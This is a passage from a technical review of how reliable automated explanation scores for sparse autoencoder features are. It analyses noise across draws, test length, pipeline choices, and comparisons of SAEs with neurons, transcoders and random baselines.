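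For Apertus-8B, they report that all the effects are small, but the means and standard deviations in their appendix don't support this for detection. The BatchTopK SAE averages 0.700 (standard deviation 0.152), and the Matryoshka SAE averages 0.619 (standard deviation 0.055). Cohen's d is about 0.7 if the groups are the same size, and at least 0.5 whatever their sizes. The gap between BatchTopK and the standard SAE is about as large.

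It is still hard to attribute this gap to the architecture, because the BatchTopK SAE's scores vary between experiments even under the same condition. Four of the experiments include the same default condition, with the Pile, Gemini Flash, the ten strongest sequences and the original wording, so only the random sample of features should differ. The table gives means for this condition, with standard deviations in brackets.

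| Experiment | Detection, Pythia | Detection, Apertus | Simulation, Apertus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus | 0.655 (0.086) | 0.694 (0.146) | 0.532 (0.418) |
| Explainer | 0.643 (0.058) | 0.617 (0.052) | 0.672 (0.225) |
| Paraphrase | 0.671 (0.103) | 0.703 (0.157) | 0.492 (0.437) |
| Architecture | 0.657 (0.095) | 0.700 (0.152) | 0.508 (0.436) |

On Apertus-8B, the explainer experiment differs from the other three by about 0.08 in detection, roughly eight standard errors, and its spread is only a third as wide. Its results are almost identical to those of the Matryoshka SAE. The experiments may have treated features with fewer than ten activating sequences differently. A test with one or two activating sequences gives much more extreme scores than a test with ten, so including such features in only some experiments would change both the mean and the spread. Whatever the cause, an undocumented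 difference in the pipeline had as large an effect as the architecture. This is stronger evidence for the study's warning about comparing scores across papers than the variance shares are.

The instability of single features affects averages much less. If the errors are independent across features, the mean detection score of a Pythia draw has a standard error below 0.004. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about SAEBench, after running each of the benchmark's tests five times with different random seeds on an SAE for Gemma 2 2B. The paper judges a single run of the automated explanation test reliable for almost any plausible comparison between SAEs, with a detection threshold well below 0.04. But new seeds don't reveal errors that all features share. A change of corpus, explainer or scorer can move the whole average, and so can whatever shifted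 the simulation scores from draw to draw.

### How much a larger test would help

If test noise causes most of the disagreement between draws, more test examples should reduce it. SAEBench's explanation score, as set out in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025), is simply the share of $m$ test sequences on which the judge is right. If a scorer has a probability $p$ of being right on each one and the answers are independent, the error variance of a feature's score is

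$$\sigma^2_{\text{error}} = \frac{p(1-p)}{m}$$

At 70% accuracy, the variance from sampling test items is 0.0105 with 20 items and 0.00105 with 200. The table shows the resulting ICC when the features' true scores have a variance of 0.01 (a standard deviation of 0.1), and when they differ half as much.

| Test items per feature | Error variance | ICC, features differ by 0.1 | ICC, features differ by 0.05 |
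|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.0105 | 0.49 | 0.19 |
| 50 | 0.0042 | 0.70 | 0.37 |
| 100 | 0.0021 | 0.83 | 0.54 |
| 200 | 0.00105 | 0.90 | 0.70 |

With a standard deviation of 0.1, lengthening the test alone raises reliability from just below the "poor" threshold to excellent, with the same explanations and scorer. Twenty test items are too few to determine whether automated explanation scores are unreliable in general or only when the test is this short. Paulo and colleagues used 200 items per feature, so the low ICC values here shouldn't be assumed to apply to their detection scores.

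The formula is an illustration and doesn't fit the study's data well. At 62% accuracy, 20 independent answers would give a variance of about 0.012, but the detection scores within a Pythia draw have a total variance of only 0.003. The scorer's answers must be more regular than the formula assumes. For instance, the scorer may reject almost every non-activating sequence, so that half the test adds hardly any noise.

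A second calculation avoids this assumption by starting from the measured ICC. If the noise is independent from one draw to the next, averaging a feature's scores over $q$ draws raises the ICC to

$$\text{ICC}_q = \frac{q\,\text{ICC}}{1+(q-1)\,\text{ICC}}$$

For detection, averaging ten draws would raise the ICC from 0.18 to 0.68 on Pythia-160M and from 0.07 to 0.43 on Apertus-8B. Reaching 0.75 would take 14 draws on Pythia-160M and 40 on Apertus-8B. Making the test ten times longer should help about as much, as long as the added sequences are as informative as the first ones. On Apertus-8B, even a 200-item test might be too short to rank these features reliably, because their average scores are so close.

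The longer test needs a much larger corpus, because half of the active Apertus features had fewer than ten activating sequences. It also needs to remove the overlap between the sequences used for explanation and those used for testing. Van der Ben and colleagues call the test sequences held out, but according to the study's description, the explainer sees a feature's ten strongest sequences and the detection test also uses the ten strongest as its activating examples.

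### The stability check and the reporting checklist

Van der Ben and colleagues propose that researchers run a stability check before they attribute a difference in scores to the SAEs. The researchers choose one factor, by default the random draw, and repeat the evaluation several times, changing only that factor. They then check that the ICC is at least 0.5 and that the lift for the top features is at least 2. Repeating the draw takes little compute at this scale. Five draws on Pythia-160M took 5,970 calls to a language model, or about 25 per feature.

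Their own evaluation would fail this check because the ICC across draws is below 0.5 for all four scores on both models. That failure would have correctly indicated that they should not select features based on a single draw.

The threshold for lift is less useful. With 250 features and lists of ten, one shared feature gives a lift of about 2.6, which is enough to pass. Two random lists share at least one feature about a third of the time, so a check based on two runs would often pass by chance. Averaging over more pairs of runs or using longer lists makes this less likely.

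The accompanying checklist asks authors to report:

- the name, size and domain of the corpus;
- the number of activating examples and how the researchers selected them;
- the number of independent draws;
- the explainer's name and version;
- at least one measure of stability.

It leaves out the scorer, the prompts and the size of the test, even though the study attributes the instability across draws to the test sequences. The table applies the two proposals to problems from this and earlier sections.

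| Problem | Stability check across draws | Reporting checklist |
|---|---|---|
| Top features selected by luck | Detects it | Shows readers that there was only one draw |
| Too few test examples | Gives a low ICC without identifying the cause | Misses it |
| Two papers use different corpora | Misses it unless the corpus is the factor varied | Reveals it |
| Two papers use different scorers | Misses it | Misses it |
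| Test items reveal the answer | Misses it, and may even give a high ICC | Misses it |
| Explanations are too broad, but the test has no near misses | Misses it | Misses it |

Papers could easily report the size of the test, which would help readers judge how far to trust the verdict on a single feature. *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), which studies features of a model that predicts the structure of biological molecules, reports 24 to 54 trials per feature for its intruder test, with a median of 42. A feature counts as interpretable if the judge's accuracy is at least 0.5, against a chance level of 0.2. Even with 24 trials, a judge that guessed would reach 0.5 no more than about once in a thousand times.

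The check would also be more informative if it separated the effect of drawing new test examples from the effect of drawing new examples to show the explainer. Researchers could first keep each explanation fixed and score it on several new sets of test examples, which measures test noise alone. They could then generate new explanations from different shown examples and score them all on one large, fixed test. If scores vary only in the first experiment, a longer test would fix the problem. If they also vary in the second, the explanations depend on which examples the explainer sees, and a longer test would not fix that.

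## Which conclusions about sparse autoencoders depend on these choices

Most published claims based on explanation scores are comparisons, for example that SAE features are easier to explain than neurons. Even a pipeline choice with a large effect on scores matters to such a claim only if it changes the two scores by different amounts.

### Equal and unequal shifts

Suppose a researcher compares SAE A with SAE B using a small explainer, then repeats the comparison with a large one. In this invented example, the top row shows the original result and the other rows show two possible results of the repeated comparison.

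| | SAE A | SAE B | B minus A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small explainer | 0.70 | 0.68 | −0.02 |
| Large explainer, equal shift | 0.76 | 0.74 | −0.02 |
| Large explainer, unequal shift | 0.74 | 0.78 | +0.04 |

With the equal shift, the large explainer raises both scores by 0.06, so A still scores higher. With the unequal shift, it raises A's score by 0.04 and B's by 0.10, so B scores higher. This could happen if B had more features whose pattern only a capable explainer can recognise.

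To detect an unequal shift, the researcher has to score both SAEs under both pipelines. The four averages give the interaction, which is the change in the gap between the SAEs when the pipeline changes from 1 to 2:

$$I = (B_2 - A_2) - (B_1 - A_1)$$

It is 0 for the equal shift and 0.06 for the unequal one. If each SAE contributes $n$ features, scores have a standard deviation of $\sigma$, and a feature's scores under the two pipelines correlate at $\rho$, then

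$$\text{SE}(I) = 2\sigma\sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{n}}$$

With 500 features per SAE, a standard deviation of 0.14 and a correlation of 0.8, the standard error is about 0.006, so the experiment would usually detect an interaction of 0.02. Drawing different features for each pipeline would more than double the standard error.

A change in method can shift two SAEs' scores by different amounts without changing which one scores higher. When Llama 3.1 8B is the scorer instead of the 70B model, fuzzing scores exceed chance by only about three-quarters as much. That would shrink a gap of 0.14 between two SAEs to 0.10 or 0.11 but keep their order. Claims about how much better one SAE is are therefore more sensitive to these choices than claims about which one is better.

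### Pipeline effects next to published differences

Paulo and colleagues used the same kind of score to measure pipeline effects and differences between SAEs, so readers can compare the two. The table gives median fuzzing scores.

| What changes | Medians | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| **Pipeline choices, tested on the 131,000-feature SAE** | | |
| Explainer: Llama 3.1 8B to 70B | 0.70 to 0.76 | 0.06 |
| Sampling: top to quantile | 0.73 to 0.77 | 0.04 |
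| Shown examples: 10 to 40 | 0.73 to 0.76 | 0.03 |
| Adding step-by-step reasoning | 0.76 to 0.76 | 0.00 |
| **Comparisons with the 131,000-feature SAE** | | |
| 16,000-feature SAE | 0.73 to 0.76 | 0.03 |
| Top 32 neurons | 0.62 to 0.76 | 0.14 |
| SAE with random, untrained weights | 0.55 to 0.76 | 0.21 |

The larger gap, between SAE features and neurons, isn't necessarily more robust to pipeline changes than the gap between SAE sizes. A better pipeline would eliminate the 0.14 gap with neurons if it raised their scores by 0.14 more than it raised those of SAE features. The 0.03 gap between SAE sizes would remain if a new pipeline changed the scores for both sizes equally.

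That would be a surprisingly large difference, because no single choice in the test bed moved the median by more than about 0.07. But those effects were all measured on one SAE, and nobody seems to have measured them on the neurons or the untrained SAE. The effects could well be larger for neurons. Many neurons have several unrelated meanings, so extra examples or a more capable explainer might improve their explanations more.

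### SAE features and neurons

Neurons are active on far more tokens than SAE features are. To make the comparison fairer, Paulo and colleagues counted a neuron as active on a token only if it was among the 32 most active neurons on that token. They also tried a looser limit of 256.

| Language model | Units | Fuzzing | Detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | SAE with 131,000 features | 0.76 | 0.74 |
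| | Top 32 neurons | 0.62 | 0.59 |
| | Top 256 neurons | 0.59 | 0.57 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | SAE with 262,000 features | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| | Top 32 neurons | 0.55 | 0.53 |
| | Top 256 neurons | 0.54 | 0.53 |

The SAE features score much higher than the neurons on both models, and the Llama neurons score little better than random explanations. The stricter limit raises the Gemma neurons' score by 0.03, so the size of the gap depends partly on how researchers decide that a neuron is active.

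An earlier study, *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023), scored explanations on the standard mix of top and random excerpts, then on random excerpts alone. The scores fell significantly, but SAE features still beat the baselines (including neurons), especially in early layers. The paper argues that random excerpts probably understate this lead, because SAE features fire less often in them than the baselines do.

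*Sparse Transformer* (2026) also tests neurons alone. GPT-4o mini describes a neuron from the contexts that activate it most strongly, then uses the description to classify ten excerpts that activate the neuron and ten that don't. Three ordinary models of different widths averaged 0.565, 0.605 and 0.667 over 100 neurons each. These scores are close to those of Paulo and colleagues, despite a different explainer and top sampling instead of quantile sampling. A version of the widest model that allows only a few active neurons scored 0.866, which suggests that neurons score low because so many fire at once.

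The FADE results of Puri and colleagues are less one-sided. With activation values in the prompt, SAE features scored higher than neurons from the same layer on responsiveness (0.80 against 0.76) and purity (0.72 against 0.64), but lower on clarity (0.59 against 0.67). The way clarity works may account for the neurons' lead. If a feature is silent on all ordinary text and fires on a share $s$ of the text generated from its explanation, then

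$$\text{clarity} = 2\left(s + \frac{1-s}{2}\right) - 1 = s$$

A sparse autoencoder feature gets no credit for generated text that doesn't activate it, while a neuron with a non-zero value on almost every token gets credit if its activations tend to be even slightly higher on the generated text.

Explanations predict the activity of SAE features better than the activity of neurons across several explainers, two sampling methods and different kinds of test. No study covered here tests both features and neurons with two pipelines that differ in only one explainer setting, so the size of this advantage is much less certain than its direction.

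### Wider and narrower SAEs

Paulo and colleagues conclude that SAEs with more features score higher, and *SAEBench* (2025) reports that larger SAEs generally have more interpretable individual features. But the 2023 study of SAEs and baselines describes scores as consistent across sizes, and Puri and colleagues found that the wider SAE scored lower on all their measures.

Boggust and colleagues came closest to the two-by-two experiment by testing three prompts on two SAEs of different widths for Gemma 2 2B. The table shows how scores change from the narrower SAE to the wider one.

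| Study and explanation method | Number of features | Fuzzing | Detection | Clarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paulo and colleagues | 16,000 to 131,000 | +0.03 | +0.04 | – |
| Boggust and colleagues, highlighted text | 16,000 to 65,000 | −0.01 | −0.01 | −0.14 |
| Boggust and colleagues, token list | 16,000 to 65,000 | −0.02 | −0.01 | −0.09 |
| Boggust and colleagues, structured language | 16,000 to 65,000 | +0.02 | 0.00 | −0.10 |
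| Puri and colleagues, own explanations | 16,000 to 65,000 | – | – | −0.11 |
| Puri and colleagues, Neuronpedia's explanations | 16,000 to 65,000 | – | – | −0.14 |

With fuzzing, a researcher who tried only the token list would have drawn a different conclusion about SAE width from one who tried only the structured language. The wider SAE scores 0.02 lower than the narrower one with the token list and 0.02 higher with the structured language, an interaction of 0.04. Boggust and colleagues used 100 features per layer, or 2,600 per SAE if they covered all 26 layers. The interaction would then be about seven standard errors, and still more than three if rounding exaggerates it as much as possible. The prompts differ in more than output form, so the form may not be the cause.

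Clarity, by contrast, falls with all five methods as the SAE gets wider, which is to be expected if wider SAEs have narrower features. If features don't activate on ordinary text, a drop in clarity from 0.57 to 0.46 means that the share of generated text that activates them fell from 57% to 46%. A wider SAE can therefore have features that are easy to recognise in existing text but hard to activate with new text.

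The results of Paulo and colleagues also depend on how we count the features that fired too rarely to test, which make up a larger share of the larger SAE. If all of these had scored 0.5, the medians would be about 0.68 for the larger SAE, as calculated earlier, and 0.71 for the smaller one, which reverses the order. This assumption is harsh, but even a milder one would leave little of the larger SAE's 0.03 lead.

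Hard negatives could also affect the two SAEs differently. Paulo and colleagues expect tests that rely too heavily on activating text to become less precise as SAEs grow and their features become more specific. They also cite work showing that many explanations can't distinguish a feature from others with a similar direction. A wider SAE has more of these similar features, so its lead over the narrower one with random negatives might shrink or disappear with hard negatives, though nobody appears to have tested this.

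Current evidence doesn't support the general claim that wider SAEs are more interpretable. A study can support the claim for a particular measure, prompt and set of features, but another reasonable choice of these can give the opposite result.

### Transcoders and SAEs

Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose conclude that transcoder features are significantly more interpretable than SAE features. Most of their comparisons use skip transcoders, which add a direct linear connection from input to output. They trained the SAEs and transcoders on the same data and used Llama 3.1 70B as both explainer and scorer. The table gives average scores, converted to the scale used in the rest of this report.

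| Language model | Active features | Fuzzing, SAE | Fuzzing, skip transcoder | Detection, SAE | Detection, skip transcoder | Simulation, SAE | Simulation, skip transcoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 32 | 0.746 | 0.864 | 0.702 | 0.809 | 0.28 | 0.47 |
| Pythia-160M | 64 | 0.718 | 0.869 | 0.672 | 0.811 | 0.30 | 0.42 |
| Pythia-410M | 32 | 0.784 | 0.895 | 0.727 | 0.838 | 0.35 | 0.51 |
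| Llama 3.2 1B | 32 | 0.772 | 0.857 | 0.717 | 0.794 | 0.34 | 0.44 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 32 | 0.805 | 0.846 | 0.758 | 0.796 | 0.35 | 0.44 |

The skip transcoder scores higher in every comparison. Its fuzzing lead ranges from 0.041 on Gemma to 0.151 on Pythia-160M, and with 500 features per setting, even 0.041 is well above the noise. The lead is smallest on the largest model, so a gap of 0.1 may not carry over to much larger models.

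The conclusion therefore holds across four language models and three scores, but it was tested with only one prompt, one sampling method and one explainer. Changing the sampling and the test together would probably change the size of the transcoders' lead. Their explanations stay more accurate on weak activations, so a test on only the strongest examples would hide much of their advantage, though their lower rate of false alarms might preserve some of it.

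The SAEs in this comparison reconstruct the output of the model's feedforward (MLP) layers, so the results don't directly show that transcoders beat SAEs trained on the residual stream. Paulo and colleagues found slightly higher fuzzing scores for residual stream SAEs on Llama 3.1 8B (0.81 against 0.79). Transcoders and SAEs performed about equally in sparse probing, which tests whether a few features contain enough information to classify text. Transcoder features are easier to explain, but that doesn't necessarily make them more useful in other ways.

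### Architecture rankings in SAEBench

*Rethinking SAE Evaluation* lists 252 of the SAEs that SAEBench compares, covering seven architectures, three widths, two language models and six levels of sparsity. Width and sparsity can both affect scores, and with this range researchers can compare architectures while keeping both similar.

The explanation scores in such a ranking come from one pipeline, so they share its weaknesses. The test has only four activating excerpts per feature, and a feature that fires on a small subset of a concept can still get a high score, which could favour some architectures. SAEBench reports that larger SAEs can become worse at isolating concepts unless their architecture is hierarchical, as in Matryoshka SAEs. Hard negatives taken from related features might therefore lower the scores of non-hierarchical SAEs more. If so, a Matryoshka SAE that ranks below them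 when the negatives are random text could rank above them when the negatives are hard.

*CE-Bench* (2025) provides a limited cross-check. It scores 36 SAEs with 65,000 features from six architectures, using a different method based on how features respond to contrasting texts. TopK and P-anneal SAEs scored highest, in close agreement with SAEBench. TopK keeps a fixed number of features active per token, and P-anneal gradually changes the sparsity penalty during training. However, CE-Bench treats SAEBench's results as ground truth, so the agreement is better evidence that its method reproduces those results than that the ranking is right. It also leaves out Matryoshka, which it describes as SAEBench's strongest architecture.

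*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* tested SAEBench's measures by repeating them with new random seeds, comparing them with known features in synthetic SAEs, and checking whether they can distinguish stages of training. Two measures unrelated to explanations failed more than one of these checks. Even the most reliable measure, a form of sparse probing, had trouble separating variants of the same architecture. Rankings of close variants are therefore doubtful for reasons unrelated to the explainer.

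Van der Ben and colleagues found small differences between architectures, and which architecture did better depended on the score used. However, they held the pipeline fixed throughout the comparison. No one appears to have published an SAEBench ranking repeated with a different explainer, prompt and set of test examples. A large lead at several widths and sparsity levels is reasonable evidence of a difference between architectures, but a lead of 0.02 at one setting is not.

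### Trained features and random baselines

A random baseline shows how high a score can be without the property researchers believe it measures. Three studies randomised different parts of the system and got very different results.

| What is random | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The whole SAE, on a trained language model | Trained SAE on the same model | Fuzzing 0.55 against 0.76 |
| Feature directions or activation patterns in the SAE | Fully trained SAE | Interpretability 0.87 against 0.90 |
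| The language model, with an SAE trained on it | SAE trained on a normal language model | Similar scores in many settings |

Training an SAE clearly makes its features easier to explain than those of an entirely random one. In the first row's comparison, from Paulo and colleagues, the middle half of the scores runs from 0.50 to 0.60 for the random SAE and from 0.67 to 0.86 for the trained one. The result also holds in their intervention test, which uses different prompts, a Llama 3.1 8B explainer and no prediction of activations. In that test, explanations better described the effects of increasing a feature's activation when the feature came from the trained SAE, particularly with strong interventions.

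*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares full SAEs with stronger baselines, in which some parts of the SAE stay random while the rest can adapt to them during training. These baselines nearly matched full SAEs in interpretability, sparse probing (0.69 against 0.72) and causal editing (0.73 against 0.72). The interpretability gap of 0.03 is no larger than the effect of showing 40 examples instead of ten, so a different pipeline could plausibly widen or close it. But the paper's main point doesn't depend on this gap alone, because sparse probing doesn't use explanations and gives a similar result.

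In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models of a wide range of sizes, with weights randomised in several ways. In many settings, explanation scores were similar to those for trained models, even though a random model has learned nothing about language.

This is likely because a random model still receives different input for different tokens, so an SAE can find features that fire on particular words. These features are easy to explain. Suppose they make up 80% of a random model's features and score 0.95, while the rest are noise and score 0.5. The average score is 0.86. If 40% of a trained model's features are word features that score 0.95, and the other 60% depend on context and score 0.80, its average is also 0.86.

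In this invented case, a more capable explainer that raised the scores of context-dependent features to 0.88 would raise the trained model's average to 0.91 and leave the random model's unchanged. Similar scores from one pipeline therefore don't prove that every pipeline would give similar scores. Heap and colleagues varied the language models and the randomisation, which supports their result across models but doesn't test whether a different pipeline would show a difference.

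Even with a better pipeline, the average score would not measure what a language model has learned, because a feature that responds only to a single word can deserve a perfect score. Heap and colleagues recommend routinely using random baselines and adding measures of how abstract a feature is. Without these, a high average shows that the features are easy to explain, but they could be trivial.

### Features whose removal harms the model most

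Researchers often look first at the features whose removal most harms a language model's predictions. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* finds that ranking features this way is misleading in many models. In these models, one direction accounts for most of the variation in the activations, and a standard SAE may reconstruct it from dozens of features that also point partly in other directions. Those other components cancel when the features fire together. Removing one feature leaves them partly uncancelled, which makes that feature look important.

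The main evidence for this doesn't depend on explanations, so changing the explainer, prompt or test examples couldn't affect it. The study trained SAEs with different random seeds and counted a feature as shared if another SAE had one pointing in a similar enough direction. In the five most affected models, an average of 43.5 to 48 of the 50 most important features had no match, compared with 19 to 27 of 50 random features.

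The study also measured how easy these features are to explain. For standard SAEs, the table shows the average score of the 100 most damaging features minus the average score of 100 random features. It covers both kinds of non-activating text, and includes results with Qwen2.5-32B as explainer and Mistral Small 24B as scorer, and with the roles swapped.

| Language model | Qwen explains, random text | Qwen explains, hard negatives | Mistral explains, random text | Mistral explains, hard negatives |
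|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | −0.283 | −0.266 | −0.049 | −0.043 |
| Pythia-160M | −0.157 | −0.102 | −0.078 | −0.049 |
| Pythia-1.4B | −0.222 | −0.193 | −0.065 | −0.111 |
| Pythia-6.9B | −0.244 | −0.173 | −0.146 | −0.119 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | −0.268 | −0.161 | −0.178 | −0.048 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +0.016 | +0.105 | +0.048 | +0.088 |
| Gemma-2-2B | −0.032 | −0.029 | +0.003 | −0.021 |
| Gemma-2-9B | −0.072 | −0.055 | −0.049 | −0.049 |

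For the five most affected models, the damaging features are harder to explain than random ones, whichever model writes the explanation and whichever negatives the test uses. They score lower in all 20 comparisons, but the average gap ranges from 0.07 to 0.23 depending on these choices. The result doesn't hold for every language model, because on Llama-3.1-8B the damaging features score higher than random ones.

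The benefit of bypass training for these features depends more on the pipeline. On GPT-2, swapping the roles of Qwen and Mistral changes the gain against random text by 0.21. This interaction is more than five standard errors if the two results are independent. The evidence for bypass training is stronger on reproducibility. In the models with this problem, the share of the 50 most important features with a match in another run rises from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5% with bypass training.

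The training objective also affects whether features recur across runs, which can again be measured without explanations. On GPT-2, only 5.5% of the 50 most important features recur across runs for TopK SAEs, compared with 100% for SAEs that penalise the size of activations directly. This measure distinguishes the architectures much more clearly than any of the explanation scores do.

### Single features for steering and auditing

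All these conclusions are about averages, in which many errors cancel. Steering a model with a particular feature, or auditing a model by reading explanations, requires individual explanations to be right. A pipeline can be good enough for the averages and still be too unreliable for these uses.

One reason is that high scores are partly luck. If a feature has an observed score $x$, the average over all features is $\mu$, and reliability is measured by the ICC, a rough estimate of the feature's lasting score is

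$$\mu + \text{ICC}\,(x - \mu)$$

Van der Ben and colleagues' detection scores for Pythia-160M have an average of 0.62 and an ICC of 0.18 across draws. With these values, a feature that scores 0.80 has an estimated average of only about 0.65 over many draws. With an ICC of 0.9, the estimate would be 0.78. A longer test therefore matters much more for selecting features than for comparing SAEs.

An explanation can reliably score high and still leave out an important condition. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, 6.1% of high-scoring features fired on no more than half of the text generated to activate them. These features have little effect on an average. But if an audit relies on ten high-scoring features, and they are independent, there is a 47% chance that at least one has this problem.

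Low-scoring explanations are often too vague to use. Paulo and colleagues show eight explanations, not selected for quality, for features that fire in an ordinary sentence. One describes feminine pronouns and nouns and scores 0.95 and 0.88. Another begins "Proper nouns and common nouns that refer to people, places, ideas, or concepts" and scores 0.68 and 0.56. An SAE with a respectable median score could have both explanations, but an auditor would learn almost nothing from the second.

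Even an accurate explanation may not help with steering, because detection and fuzzing measure where a feature fires, not what it does to the output. Paulo and colleagues found a feature that makes Gemma 2 9B write words associated with reputation, but the inputs that activate it have no simple description. Its detection score is 0.6, so a researcher who kept only features with high scores would discard it. Across features, fuzzing and intervention scores were slightly negatively correlated, so a high fuzzing score is a poor reason to choose a feature for steering.

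*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* shows how much the choice of features can affect results. The edits changed the activations of five of the 50 most important features to try to make the language model switch between "is" and "are". An edit counted as a success only if a control edit left the model's preference unchanged. With the ordinary importance ranking, no edit succeeded on GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B or Qwen-2.5-7B. Excluding features partly aligned with the dominant direction raised the success rates to 9.0%, 31.9% and 4.2%, respectively, with the same SAEs.

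Anyone who relies on a single feature should therefore test it directly. For steering, they should change the feature's activation and measure the effect, and do the same with a control that should have no effect. For auditing, they should check the explanation on fresh text, including some that fits it and some that is similar but doesn't fit. An auditor also has to consider features that a search of the explanations may have missed, since a feature with a wrong explanation won't appear in a search for what it really responds to.
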